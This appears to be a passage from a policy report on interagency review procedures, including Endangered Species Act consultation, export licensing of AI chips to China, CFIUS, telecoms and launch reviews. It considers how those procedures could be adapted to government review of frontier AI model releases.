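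If the dock may affect the salmon but probably won't harm them, the Corps can consult informally. The two agencies exchange information, and the applicant may agree to changes, such as building outside the spawning season. The process ends when NMFS agrees in writing that harm is unlikely. A 2019 rule gives NMFS 60 days to answer, and its silence does not count as agreement.

If harm is likely, the Corps has to consult formally. The regulations allow 90 days for the consultation and another 45 for NMFS to write its biological opinion. The 90 days don't start until NMFS has the information it needs. When a private applicant is waiting, the agencies must explain in writing why the consultation needs more than 90 days, and they need the applicant's consent if it will take 150 days or more.

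During consultation, section 7(d) bars the Corps and the applicant from any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out a less harmful design. The applicant can keep drawing plans but can't pour concrete on the spawning ground.

The biological opinion states whether the dock is likely to jeopardize the salmon, that is, to appreciably reduce their chances of surviving and recovering in the wild. If so, NMFS must suggest any "reasonable and prudent alternatives" that it believes would avoid jeopardy. Li told a House subcommittee that these alternatives must be economically and technically feasible (*Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*, 2017). NMFS therefore has to look for a version of the dock that the Corps could permit.

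A dock that doesn't threaten the species may still kill some fish. In that case NMFS adds an incidental take statement. "Take" is the act's term for killing, harming, harassing or capturing a protected animal, which is normally illegal. The statement specifies how much take NMFS expects and what the builder must do to limit it. *Protecting Species or Hindering Energy Development* (Taylor, Webb and Puig-Williams, 2016) notes that these measures may involve only minor changes and cannot alter a project's basic design or location. A builder who complies is safe from prosecution for the take the statement covers.

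### Why an advisory opinion binds

After consultation, the Corps still formally makes the decision. The Supreme Court explained in Bennett v. Spear (1997) why this leaves an agency little real freedom. The Bureau of Reclamation had consulted FWS about two protected fish species in its Klamath irrigation project, on the border of Oregon and California. FWS found that the project was likely to jeopardize them and proposed keeping more water in two reservoirs. The bureau agreed, and ranchers and irrigation districts that expected to lose water sued.

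They sued over the FWS opinion, and the government replied that the bureau, not FWS, had made the decision. The Court unanimously rejected this argument, finding that a biological opinion is advisory in theory but has a "powerful coercive effect" in practice.

The incidental take statement explains much of that effect. An agency that follows its terms may lawfully kill a certain number of fish. If it disregards them, it loses that protection, and its employees could face civil and even criminal penalties. The agency also still has its own duty not to jeopardize the species, and a judge would have the expert agency's contrary view on file, as in the Westway case.

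The ruling also helped people who think a reviewing agency has been too cautious. Because the biological opinion itself has legal consequences, the ranchers could challenge it in court. An AI developer whose release stalled because of an unpublished objection from the NSA would have nothing comparable to challenge.

### What 88,290 consultations show

*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015) analyzed every consultation that FWS recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Of the 88,290 cases, 81,461 ended informally and 6,829 went through formal consultation, according to the law blog Endangered Species Law and Policy. The median duration was 13 days for informal consultations and 62 for formal ones. About 20% of the formal consultations ran past 135 days, many under agreed extensions.

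FWS found jeopardy only twice, and neither finding stopped a project. One case concerned the Forest Service's use of fire retardant, and FWS withdrew its objection after the plan changed. The other concerned a California water project's effect on the delta smelt, a small fish, and the project could continue if its operators adopted the alternatives FWS proposed.

Two other studies allow a comparison. One, by Barry, Harroun and Halvorson (1992) and cited by Li, covers the act's earlier years. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) examines consultations with NMFS.

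| Reviewing agency and period | Consultations | Formal | Jeopardy findings | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWS, 1987–1991 | 73,560 | about 2,000 | 350 | 18 |
| FWS, 2008–April 2015 | 88,290 | 6,829 | 2 | 0 |
| NMFS, 2000–June 2017 | 24,893 | 4,934 | 72 | 0 |

Two consultations produced 63% of the 350 findings in the first row, so the total overstates how often FWS objected. Even without those two consultations, about 130 findings remain, or more than 6% of formal consultations, compared with a later rate of 0.03%.

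Malcom and Li both worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group with an interest in showing that the law does not hold up business. A critical letter to the journal that published their study was titled *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*. The criticism has merit, because a count of days and verdicts does not measure what it cost to redesign a road or how many developers gave up before consultation began.

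### Early influence or a rubber stamp

Defenders of consultation attribute the low number of objections to changes that agencies make in advance. Li gives the example of the Army Corps, which wrote a conservation plan for the lower Mississippi in 2013. Five months later, it committed to the plan's measures as part of its consultation on flood control and navigation. FWS found no jeopardy and finished its opinion quickly.

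Taylor and colleagues found similar negotiations in their study of energy projects on western public land. FWS staff told them that talks before the official start of consultation let developers adjust their designs and could last 18 months or more. This supports the claim that consultation shapes projects early, but it weakens the claim that consultation takes little time, because neither FWS nor the land agency generally records these earlier talks and the 62-day median excludes them.

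Consultation also moves much faster in some industries than in others. Taylor and colleagues found that it went smoothly for most oil and gas projects but tended to be long and complicated for solar and wind. Part of the difference may come from programmatic opinions, in which FWS assesses a class of similar projects once and then handles each new one briefly. Li reports that formal consultations covered by such an opinion took a median of 24 days.

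The less flattering explanation is that FWS has stopped objecting. Li suspects this is partly true. He doubts that better planning could account for every clean result over seven years, given how controversial some of the projects were. He worries that budget cuts, a growing workload and political pressure led FWS to approve projects it should have changed further. In Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2015), he asked why the agency had "virtually ceased" to find that any project threatened a species. His admission deserves some weight because it undercuts the simplest defense of the record, and his employer gained nothing from understating how well the law protects wildlife.

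#### What lead agencies miss on their own

The NMFS data provide a more direct test because they include the lead agency's view before NMFS responded. Several administrations have wanted to let agencies judge their own projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Consultation Regulations of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, the Bush administration loosened the consultation rules in its last weeks, and its successor withdrew the changes in May 2009.

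Evans and colleagues found that NMFS agreed with the lead agency 79% of the time. In 22 consultations, the lead agency had concluded that its action would not harm a species, but NMFS found that the action would jeopardize that species. Those 22 were fewer than one in a thousand consultations but almost a third of those in which NMFS found jeopardy. If the lead agencies had reviewed their own projects, these 22 would have gone ahead without a full analysis.

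Lead agencies also sometimes expected harm where NMFS found very little or none. This led to 159 unnecessary formal consultations by Evans and colleagues' count, about seven for every dangerous project the lead agencies had missed. The researchers suggest a clearer written threshold, which would save work without removing NMFS from the process.

Two features of the study call for caution. It assumes NMFS was right whenever the agencies disagreed, because no one had data on what later happened to the species. It also reports that lead agencies underestimated the harm in 71% of disagreements, but its count by species shows more overestimates (about 11,100) than underestimates (about 3,500). The difference may come from how the study counted cases. The 22 missed jeopardy findings are firmer evidence because the researchers checked the biological opinions themselves.

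#### Workload and follow-up

Workload may explain part of the gap between the two wildlife agencies. FWS handled about 12,000 consultations a year in the period Malcom and Li studied, compared with about 1,400 at NMFS. Evans and colleagues suggest that the lighter load may have given NMFS more time to analyze projects and more confidence to defend a jeopardy finding. Another explanation they offer is that the law protects many salmon populations separately, and a project can threaten a small population more easily than a whole species.

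Li reports that inflation-adjusted funding for consultation per protected species was lower in 2015 than in 2001.

FWS also knew little about whether builders kept their promises. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that FWS had no systematic way to track the monitoring reports it required. In most of the files GAO checked, staff could not account for all the reports. FWS also did not track the total harm it had allowed to most species, so it could approve many small losses one at a time without noticing that they added up to a large one.

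*Same law, diverging practice* (Evansen, Li and Malcom, 2020) compared 123 consultations on sea turtles with the agencies' own handbook and found that both agencies often neglected the effects of projects they had already approved. The formal consultations in the sample took an average of 371.5 days. A few very long cases can raise an average far above the median, and some projects that affect sea turtles are unusually large, but a developer who plans on 62 days could still face a much longer wait.

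In 2004, GAO found that the agencies often disagreed about what a complete biological assessment should contain, which kept the official clock from starting. Such delays are largely missing from the statistics, though they were easy to see in one well-documented case.

### The review before Starship's second flight

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time, from a site beside protected shorebird habitat in south Texas. The engines tore up the launch pad and scattered debris over about 1,000 acres. Some debris landed outside the area FWS had considered in its 2022 opinion on the launches. SpaceX strengthened the pad and added a deluge system that sprays up to 358,000 gallons of water to absorb heat and noise.

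The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, now had to consult FWS again. The law requires this when a change to a project could affect species in ways the first opinion did not cover. FWS said the FAA could not issue a new license until the consultation was complete, according to BNN Bloomberg.

By then SpaceX was impatient. Elon Musk declared the rocket ready on September 5, according to Behind the Black's *FAA and Fish & Wildlife approve further launches*. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX battles regulatory process that could hold up Starship test flight* (2023) reported that the FAA wrote to FWS in August, that FWS received the final biological assessment on October 5, and that the review might last into the spring. SpaceX executives complained to a Senate subcommittee about slow licensing.

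The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) issued its opinion, *Reinitiation #1 of Interagency Consultation* (2023), on November 14. How long it took depends on which date one counts from. The dates below come mainly from the opinion.

| Counting from | Date in 2023 | Days to the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA's request, as dated in the cover letter | September 1 | 74 |
| The day FWS received the request and final assessment | October 5 | 40 |
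| The day FWS acknowledged the request and formally began | October 19 | 26 |
| The end of the FAA's safety review | October 31 | 14 |

The last row comes closest to measuring the launch delay, because the rocket could not have flown before the safety review ended. SpaceNews' *FAA completes safety review for next Starship launch* reported that the FAA was still working on its environmental review, including the consultation. The FAA issued the license on November 15, so the environmental work added about 15 days, and the wildlife consultation was only part of that work. Starship flew three days later.

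Even that delay was probably avoidable. If FWS had received a complete assessment on September 1 and taken the same 40 days, it would have finished on October 11, well before the safety review ended. Instead, the agencies and SpaceX spent September discussing drafts of the assessment. FWS then used only a fraction of the time the rules allowed, which ran until March 3, 2024, according to Gizmodo (2023).

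FWS found that the deluge system would not jeopardize any species and that the water leaving the site would amount to no more than light rain. It was less sure about the metal released from the pad. Each launch could strip off up to 190 pounds of steel, including chromium and nickel that might build up in the mudflats where the birds feed. FWS acknowledged in its opinion that nobody would know how much metal spread until after the launch.

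FWS therefore required SpaceX to sample the soil before and after the flight, at set distances from the pad, and to work out a full monitoring plan with FWS within three months. If contaminants rose, SpaceX had to test wildlife and, if necessary, clean up. The company had also volunteered to film the water's spread by drone and to schedule water deliveries in daylight, when trucks are less likely to hit ocelots, an endangered wild cat. The FAA made both the requirements and the voluntary commitments conditions of the launch license.

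So the review changed how SpaceX would monitor the launch but not whether or how the rocket flew. Conservation groups thought the government had asked for far too little. In a court filing published by the American Bird Conservancy, they objected that the FAA had not prepared a new environmental assessment after an accident that required dozens of corrections. That objection concerns the FAA's duties under a different statute, and the wildlife opinion alone doesn't resolve it.

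### The exemption committee

If no alternative can save both the species and the project, the lead agency, the applicant or a governor can ask the Endangered Species Committee for an exemption. The committee is nicknamed the God Squad because it can allow a species to die out. Congress created it in 1978, months after the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small fish called the snail darter.

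The committee consists of six senior officials, with the Interior Secretary as chair, and a representative of each affected state. An exemption ordinarily needs five votes. The members must find that no reasonable alternative exists, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would protect the species, and that the project has at least regional importance. The committee cannot grant an exemption if anyone has made an irreversible commitment in the meantime. The procedure, which includes a hearing and a report, can take about 190 days. The committee's meetings and records are open to the public.

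The committee denied the Tennessee dam an exemption in 1979, and Congress then passed a law to finish it anyway. By 2017 the committee had met only three times and granted two exemptions, according to Li. He takes this as a sign that agencies can nearly always settle their conflicts in consultation.

#### The security exemption of March 2026

The statute also has a shorter route to an exemption. Under section 7(j), the committee "shall grant" one if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. No one used this provision until 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked it for oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* reports that he argued lawsuits under the act threatened a reliable fuel supply.

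On March 31, 2026, the committee granted the exemption unanimously, in its first meeting in more than 30 years. Several members said the law gave them no choice, according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*. The exemption covers exploration and development across the federal Gulf program, so agencies no longer have to consult about those activities.

The ordinary tests would have been hard to meet. In May 2025, NMFS concluded that the program was likely to jeopardize the Rice's whale, of which perhaps 50 remain, but it also proposed an alternative that would allow drilling to continue. Hegseth did not have to show that this alternative was unworkable.

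A court refused to block the meeting because it lacked jurisdiction, and environmental groups have since sued over the exemption. Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee (Aka "God Squad")* (2026) suggests that even a security exemption may require a formal application after consultation has ended, which is one possible argument against this exemption.

#### Changes to the rules

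The administration has also tried to weaken the duty through regulation. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) describes four proposals, still pending in July 2026, that would give economic considerations more weight in decisions about protecting species. One would narrow the range of effects that agencies have to count in a consultation.

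Changes to the ban on take could matter more. In September 2026, wildlife advocates quoted in Common Dreams' *Conservationists Call Trump's Latest Endangered Species Policy 'All-Out War on America's Wildlife'* (2026) attacked a policy that they said would permit accidental injuries and deaths. If accidental harm were legal, lead agencies and builders would have much less reason to want an incidental take statement or obey its terms. Biological opinions would then lose much of the force the Supreme Court described in 1997, even if Congress did not change section 7.

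### Which parts would work for frontier models

The two-stage design would be the easiest part of the procedure to copy. A lead agency could ask the NSA about any model that may add to known cyber capabilities, and the NSA could clear it in writing within two weeks if a standard test found nothing new. Only the remaining models would get a full study. More than nine in ten FWS consultations end at the first stage. The share would probably be lower for frontier models, because developers build each one to exceed the last, but a programmatic opinion could cover minor updates. Unlike the Corps with a dock, the lead agency should not be able to skip the first stage on its own judgment.

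At the second stage, a written standard, such as whether the model is likely to let an unskilled user break into a hospital network, would give the developer and a court something to check. The NSA could then be required to propose alternatives, such as access for vetted users only, before it advised against a release. The June 26 exemption for Mythos 5 was such an alternative, but it came two weeks after the shutdown.

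Section 7(d)'s ban on irreversible steps during a review also suits AI well. A similar rule would stop a developer from publishing a model's weights but still let it offer a preview on its own servers, which it could withdraw.

The science would be much harder to transfer. FWS works from a public list of species, and biologists have studied many of them for decades. A shorebird's feeding habits change little from year to year. Reviewers of AI have to judge a capability that may be only months old, and the harm depends on who uses it and how quickly defenders repair their systems. FWS handled its uncertainty about metal by requiring measurements around the launch pad. A developer can similarly monitor how people use a hosted model, but not an open-weight one.

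Section 7 also depends on a federal decision. A similar procedure would suit a department that wants to use a frontier model itself, but it could cover private releases only if Congress first gave an agency the power to decide on them.

A security exemption would need tighter limits than those in section 7(j). The Secretary of Defense oversees the NSA, which tests and uses frontier models, and almost any dispute about such a model involves national security. A drafter could limit each exemption to one model and a fixed period, and require the secretary to explain to Congress why the reviewing agency's alternatives would not work.

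A biological opinion is binding mainly because killing protected animals is already illegal, and the opinion sets terms under which it is lawful. No general federal law prohibits releasing a model that can hack into hospitals, so a developer that ignored an NSA opinion would face no comparable penalty. Congress could create one by prohibiting the release of models with certain capabilities unless the developer follows the opinion's terms, and by protecting developers that do. A developer in Anthropic's position would then have a reason to request a review before launch, and could cite the opinion if the Commerce Department later wanted to shut the model down.

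## Security reviews with deadlines: exports, foreign investment and space launches

A company that wants to export advanced chips, sell itself to a foreign buyer or launch a rocket is in much the same position as an AI developer with a new model. Both have a commercial schedule, the government may hold classified evidence about the risk, and several departments want a say. The main difference is that Congress has already given the executive branch the power to refuse exports, takeovers and launches.

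### The 90-day route for an export license

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, decides whether to license exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), lets the State, Defense and Energy departments review any license application. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had the same right until it merged into State in 1999.

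| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| State, Defense and Energy recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that disagrees with the chair appeals | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department that loses the vote appeals | 5 | 74 |
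| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department that loses again appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

The government must decide the application or send it to the president by the 90th day. The president has no deadline. Most applications should be decided sooner, because the steps after day 39 apply only when the departments disagree.

The default rule favors the exporter. A department that wants Commerce to deny a license must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If it misses the 30-day deadline or objects without giving reasons, the order treats it as having no objection.

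Commerce has the advantage in the first round of a dispute because its secretary appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, who must consider the other departments' recommendations but decides alone. The next two rounds are decided by majority vote, so State, Defense and Energy could together outvote Commerce. But to appeal the chair's decision, a department needs a Senate-confirmed official to sign a written appeal within five days, and any later appeal needs a letter from the head of the department. These requirements screen out weak objections, but also strong ones that no senior official is willing to pursue.

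An export license review can also take much longer than 90 days. The clock stops while the exporter supplies missing information, while officials check a foreign buyer or wait for a foreign government's assurances, and whenever Commerce and the exporter agree to a delay.

### Why an is-informed letter falls outside the process

The order covers "export license applications". An is-informed letter comes before any application because it creates the need for a license, so other departments had no application to review when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. If Anthropic had then applied for a license to serve its Canadian customers, State, Defense and Energy could have reviewed that request. Commerce also avoided that review by exempting some users and later withdrawing the letter.

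There is a reasonable case for letting one department impose a restriction quickly and involving others before anyone lifts it, since a mistaken export may be impossible to reverse. But the order provides no later review of the restriction, so a letter could stay in force for years without any other department having to agree that it was justified.

Exporters and the public have little recourse in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets a company ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary decision. A company can still raise constitutional claims or argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers, as Anthropic's customer argued in its lawsuit. Clinton's order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so neither the exporter nor the public could sue to enforce it if Commerce ignored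 a well-founded objection from the Defense Department.

### AI chip licenses for China

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved buyers in China in return for a 25% cut for the government. Commerce sent the license applications to State, Energy and Defense, according to *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. In January, Commerce stopped presuming it would deny such licenses. It would now consider applications case by case if the applicant met additional security requirements, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

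The departments soon disagreed about the conditions. Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*, relaying a February Financial Times report, says that Commerce had finished its analysis but State was pushing for tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. Later that month, a Commerce official told a House hearing that, as far as he knew, the department had approved no H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. More than two months had passed since the referral, and State's position probably explains some of the delay.

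Nvidia pushed for speed and looser terms. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials on a January call that Trump "wants this to go fast". Officials wanted sellers to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. BIS responded that agencies routinely discuss license conditions with companies, and that State, Defense, Energy and Commerce sign off on the final versions.

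#### What Commerce approved

Export license records are normally confidential. The 2018 act lets the House Foreign Affairs Committee publish them if it finds that secrecy is contrary to the national interest, and its chairman, Brian Mast, used that power on November 19, 2026. The documents cover applications through early May to sell Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The figures below come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

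| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All Chinese buyers | 3.4 million | 879,000 |

Commerce approved about 26% of the chips requested overall, and only 8% of Alibaba's. The review, or the rule behind it, seems to have limited sales considerably. But companies that expect cuts may request more than they need, and the totals don't show which department, if any, insisted on a lower number.

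The approval for Tencent is the hardest to explain. Commerce approved 150,000 chips for the company even though the Pentagon, one of the reviewing departments, had publicly listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2025. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts and does not prohibit exports. The Pentagon may have objected and lost, accepted the sale with conditions, or let its 30 days run out, which would count as no objection under the order. It briefly listed the other three companies in February, withdrew that version, and added them again in June, after Commerce had approved their chips.

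Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on export controls, found it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies with this designation. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that he questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The February dispute suggests that State, at least, took the risks seriously, but it is less clear how much of what State wanted was included in the licenses.

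#### Whether the reviewing agencies objected

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Her outlet, The Next Web, could not independently confirm the report. The report appeared in November and the published licensing data end in May, so the overruled objections may well concern later licenses.

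Overruling the three reviewing departments may have been legal. The Operating Committee's chair, a Commerce appointee, can decide against all three, and the decision becomes final if none of them appeals within five days. The departments could then have signed off on the license conditions, as BIS said they do, even though they had opposed granting the license.

If they did give up, it may have been because the president has the final say on any appeal and had promised the sales. After a closed session in December, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that, according to Teter, Trump had personally negotiated the government's cut with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. His statement appears in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Meeks is a political opponent of the president, but the cut itself is not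 in dispute. An official at State or Defense who wanted to block a sale would have been asking Trump to undo his own deal.

#### How Commerce could hold back a restriction

Commerce can also block other departments by doing nothing. In 2026, several departments wanted to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of helping divert Nvidia chips to China. The usual tool is the Entity List, Commerce's export blacklist. A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a company to the list by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rule that puts the decision into effect.

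Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Trump had approved action against the suspected diversion three times. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* gives the dates as May, August and November 5, and says the heads of Treasury, State and Defense and the US trade representative supported restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. His spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

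Commerce finally put Megaspeed and six other companies on the list on November 23, Lau and colleagues report. By July, BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone, its longest gap since 2008, according to figures S&P Global cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Clinton's order sets deadlines for license applications, which companies submit and follow closely, but none for restrictions that other departments propose.

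#### What reached China

As of May, none of the approved chips had shipped. Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. In the three months to October, Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China. In November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding import approvals, and Nvidia has since stopped all shipments. So for much of the year, the Chinese government may have held back the trade as much as the American review did.

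Many members of Congress now want to decide the matter themselves. Lau and colleagues describe an effort to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. A ban would reduce disagreements among the reviewing departments, but it would also prevent them from approving a harmless sale.

### Foreign investment and the power to set conditions

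The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign takeovers and some smaller investments for national security risks. The Treasury chairs it, and the other voting members include Commerce, Defense, State, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security. Companies can usually choose whether to notify it, but some deals in sensitive technology require a filing.

A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. During the first 30 days, the Director of National Intelligence prepares a classified threat analysis, which gives every member a common source of evidence. If concerns remain, the committee has another 45 days to investigate, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or send it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can prohibit a deal.

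Companies submit to this review voluntarily because clearance protects them. Once the committee clears a deal, the government generally cannot reopen it unless the companies gave false information or broke their promises. If they never notify the committee, it may investigate years after the purchase, and the president may order them to sell. Companies get no such protection if the committee doesn't respond, so they have little to gain by letting the deadline pass. Anthropic had no way to get such clearance before it launched Fable.

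The committee more often changes a deal than stops one. In mitigation agreements, buyers may promise to keep certain data in the United States, let only US citizens run a sensitive unit, or sell part of the business. In 2023 the committee reviewed 233 full notices, investigated 128 of them and adopted conditions in 35 cases, according to its annual report. Presidents have formally blocked or unwound only about a dozen deals since Congress gave them the power in 1988.

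#### Withdrawing and filing again

When 90 days are not enough, a company can ask to withdraw its notice and file a new one, which restarts the 90 days. In 2023, companies withdrew 57 notices and refiled in 43 of those cases. Refiling is only partly voluntary, because a company that insists on a decision at the deadline may be refused. It gives both sides time to agree on conditions, but it also makes the official limit a poor guide to how long difficult cases last.

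Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel went through most of these stages. The companies announced the deal in December 2023 and refiled their notice the following September. In December 2024, the committee told President Biden that its members could not agree, and he blocked the deal on January 3, 2025. President Trump ordered a new review that April. In June he allowed the purchase under a security agreement that included $11 billion of investment and a "golden share". The share lets the government block decisions such as moving the company's headquarters or shifting production abroad.

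The terms were very different from those of the original deal, so review clearly changed the transaction. It is harder to argue that the committee's expertise produced the result, because a new president took office between January and June while the risks stayed much the same.

#### A right to see the unclassified evidence

Congress barred courts from reviewing the president's decisions about foreign investment, but a company can still challenge in court the process the government used. In 2012, Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by taking its property without showing it the unclassified evidence or giving it a chance to respond.

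The ruling allowed the government to keep its classified evidence secret and to reach the same decision again. An AI developer could not be certain of the protection Ralls received, because Ralls already owned the wind farms, while courts have long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries. A statute could guarantee developers a summary of the concern and a day or two to answer it.

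### Deadlines for telecoms reviews

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses international phone services and undersea cables. It asks a group of security officials, informally called Team Telecom, for advice on applicants with significant foreign ownership. For years the group had no deadline. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied for a license in 2011, and the executive branch did not recommend refusing it until 2018. The FCC followed that advice in 2019.

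In 2020, Trump's Executive Order 13913 made the group a formal committee of the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, chaired by the Attorney General. The committee has 120 days for an initial review and can take another 90 for a second assessment if ordinary conditions would not deal with the risk. The 120 days start only when the chair decides that the applicant has answered the committee's questions completely, so an applicant can spend months on the questions before the review period begins.

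The committee can advise the FCC to grant a license, grant it with conditions or refuse it. Missing the deadline does not count as approval. If the committee intends to recommend refusal or unusual conditions, it must tell the president at least 15 days before it tells the FCC, and must report any disagreement among the departments. The FCC makes the final decision but usually defers to the committee on security.

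Team Telecom has forced at least one large physical change. Google and Facebook had helped build an undersea cable from California to Asia, with partners including a Hong Kong company. In June 2020, the committee advised the FCC to reject the connection to Hong Kong because the Chinese government might gain access to the traffic. Google and Facebook submitted a new plan that used only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines, and in December 2021 they agreed on security conditions with the departments.

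That took 18 months from the first recommendation, far more than the 210 days in the order. Most of the cable was already in the water. If the committee had raised its concern before construction, the partners could have planned a different route.

### Private rocket launches

Wildlife consultation, which helped to delay Starship, is one of several checks before the FAA licenses a private launch. In its policy review, the FAA asks the Defense Department whether the launch would harm national security, the State Department whether it conflicts with foreign policy or treaties, and NASA and other agencies whether it would interfere with their work. In a separate payload review, the FAA considers what the rocket will carry.

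The FAA generally has 180 days from accepting a license application to decide on it. If it has not decided by day 120, it must tell the applicant which issues remain and how to resolve them. The applicant does not automatically get a license if the FAA misses the 180-day deadline.

Two other features reduce repetition. The FAA can approve a class of payloads at once, so a company that launches similar satellites every month doesn't need a new review each time. It also doesn't review most matters that another agency already regulates, such as a satellite's use of radio frequencies, which the FCC handles. For AI, a comparable rule could let CAISI's tests of biological risk count in a later HHS review, unless HHS had its own contrary evidence.

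The launch rules once let a company launch a capsule without a license to bring it back, a gap that matters for any product released in stages. In June 2023, the startup Varda Space Industries launched a capsule to make drug crystals in orbit before it had that license. It also needed a military range in Utah to accept the landing. The FAA turned down its application that September, and the capsule stayed in orbit until February 2024. Two months after it landed, the FAA announced that it would check for a return license before approving the launch of any vehicle designed to come back.

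A developer can put officials in the same position if it gives thousands of customers a model before anyone has agreed on the conditions for continued use. Unlike Varda's capsule, a hosted model can be withdrawn, but officials may hesitate to require that once hospitals or banks rely on it.

### Launches of nuclear material

Spacecraft that travel far from the sun sometimes carry plutonium for heat and electricity, and future ones may carry reactors. An accident during launch could spread radioactive material. A 1977 directive required White House approval for launches carrying large amounts of such material. National Security Presidential Memorandum 20, which Trump issued in 2019, limited that requirement to the most dangerous launches.

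| Tier | What puts a launch in the tier | Who authorizes a government launch | Interagency safety board |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times a reference amount in international transport rules | The head of the agency responsible | Not required |
| II | More material than that, a reactor with low-enriched uranium, or at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that gives someone 5 to 25 rem | The head of the agency responsible | Required |
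| III | At least a one-in-a-million chance of a dose above 25 rem, or any highly enriched uranium | The president | Required |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 25 rem in 40 years. The safety board includes members from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the departments of Defense, Energy, State and Transportation. It checks the safety analysis for gaps without repeating the whole study. The Transportation Department decides on private launches through the FAA's license.

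With tiers, only a few launches go through the most demanding review, and engineers can usually work out which tier applies long before the launch date. The chance of a one-in-a-million accident is harder to verify than the amount of plutonium on board. The agency that wants to launch makes the first estimate of that chance, so an optimistic analysis could keep a mission in a lower tier.

A similar scheme for frontier models would have few measures as reliable as the weight of plutonium. A test can show whether a model broke into a particular simulated network, but better tools might let the same model do much more a month later. Reviewers would need the power to move a model into a higher tier after its release, which is rarely necessary for a spacecraft.

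### Which features went with speed and which with real changes

| Review | Who decides | Time allowed | If a reviewing agency does not answer | Where a dispute goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export license | Commerce | 30 days per department, 90 in total, with pauses | Counts as no objection | Through three committees to the president |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce | None set | No agency has a right to be asked | No set route |
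| Foreign investment | CFIUS can clear a deal, but only the president can block it | 45 + 45 days, sometimes 15 more, then 15 for the president | No automatic clearance | The president |
| Foreign-owned telecoms | The FCC, on the committee's advice | 120 + 90 days | No automatic approval | Department heads, with notice to the president |
| Private launch | The FAA | 180 days | No automatic approval | No set route |
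| Government nuclear launch | The agency head, or the president for Tier III | No fixed total | The board's review is still required in Tiers II and III | The president for Tier III |

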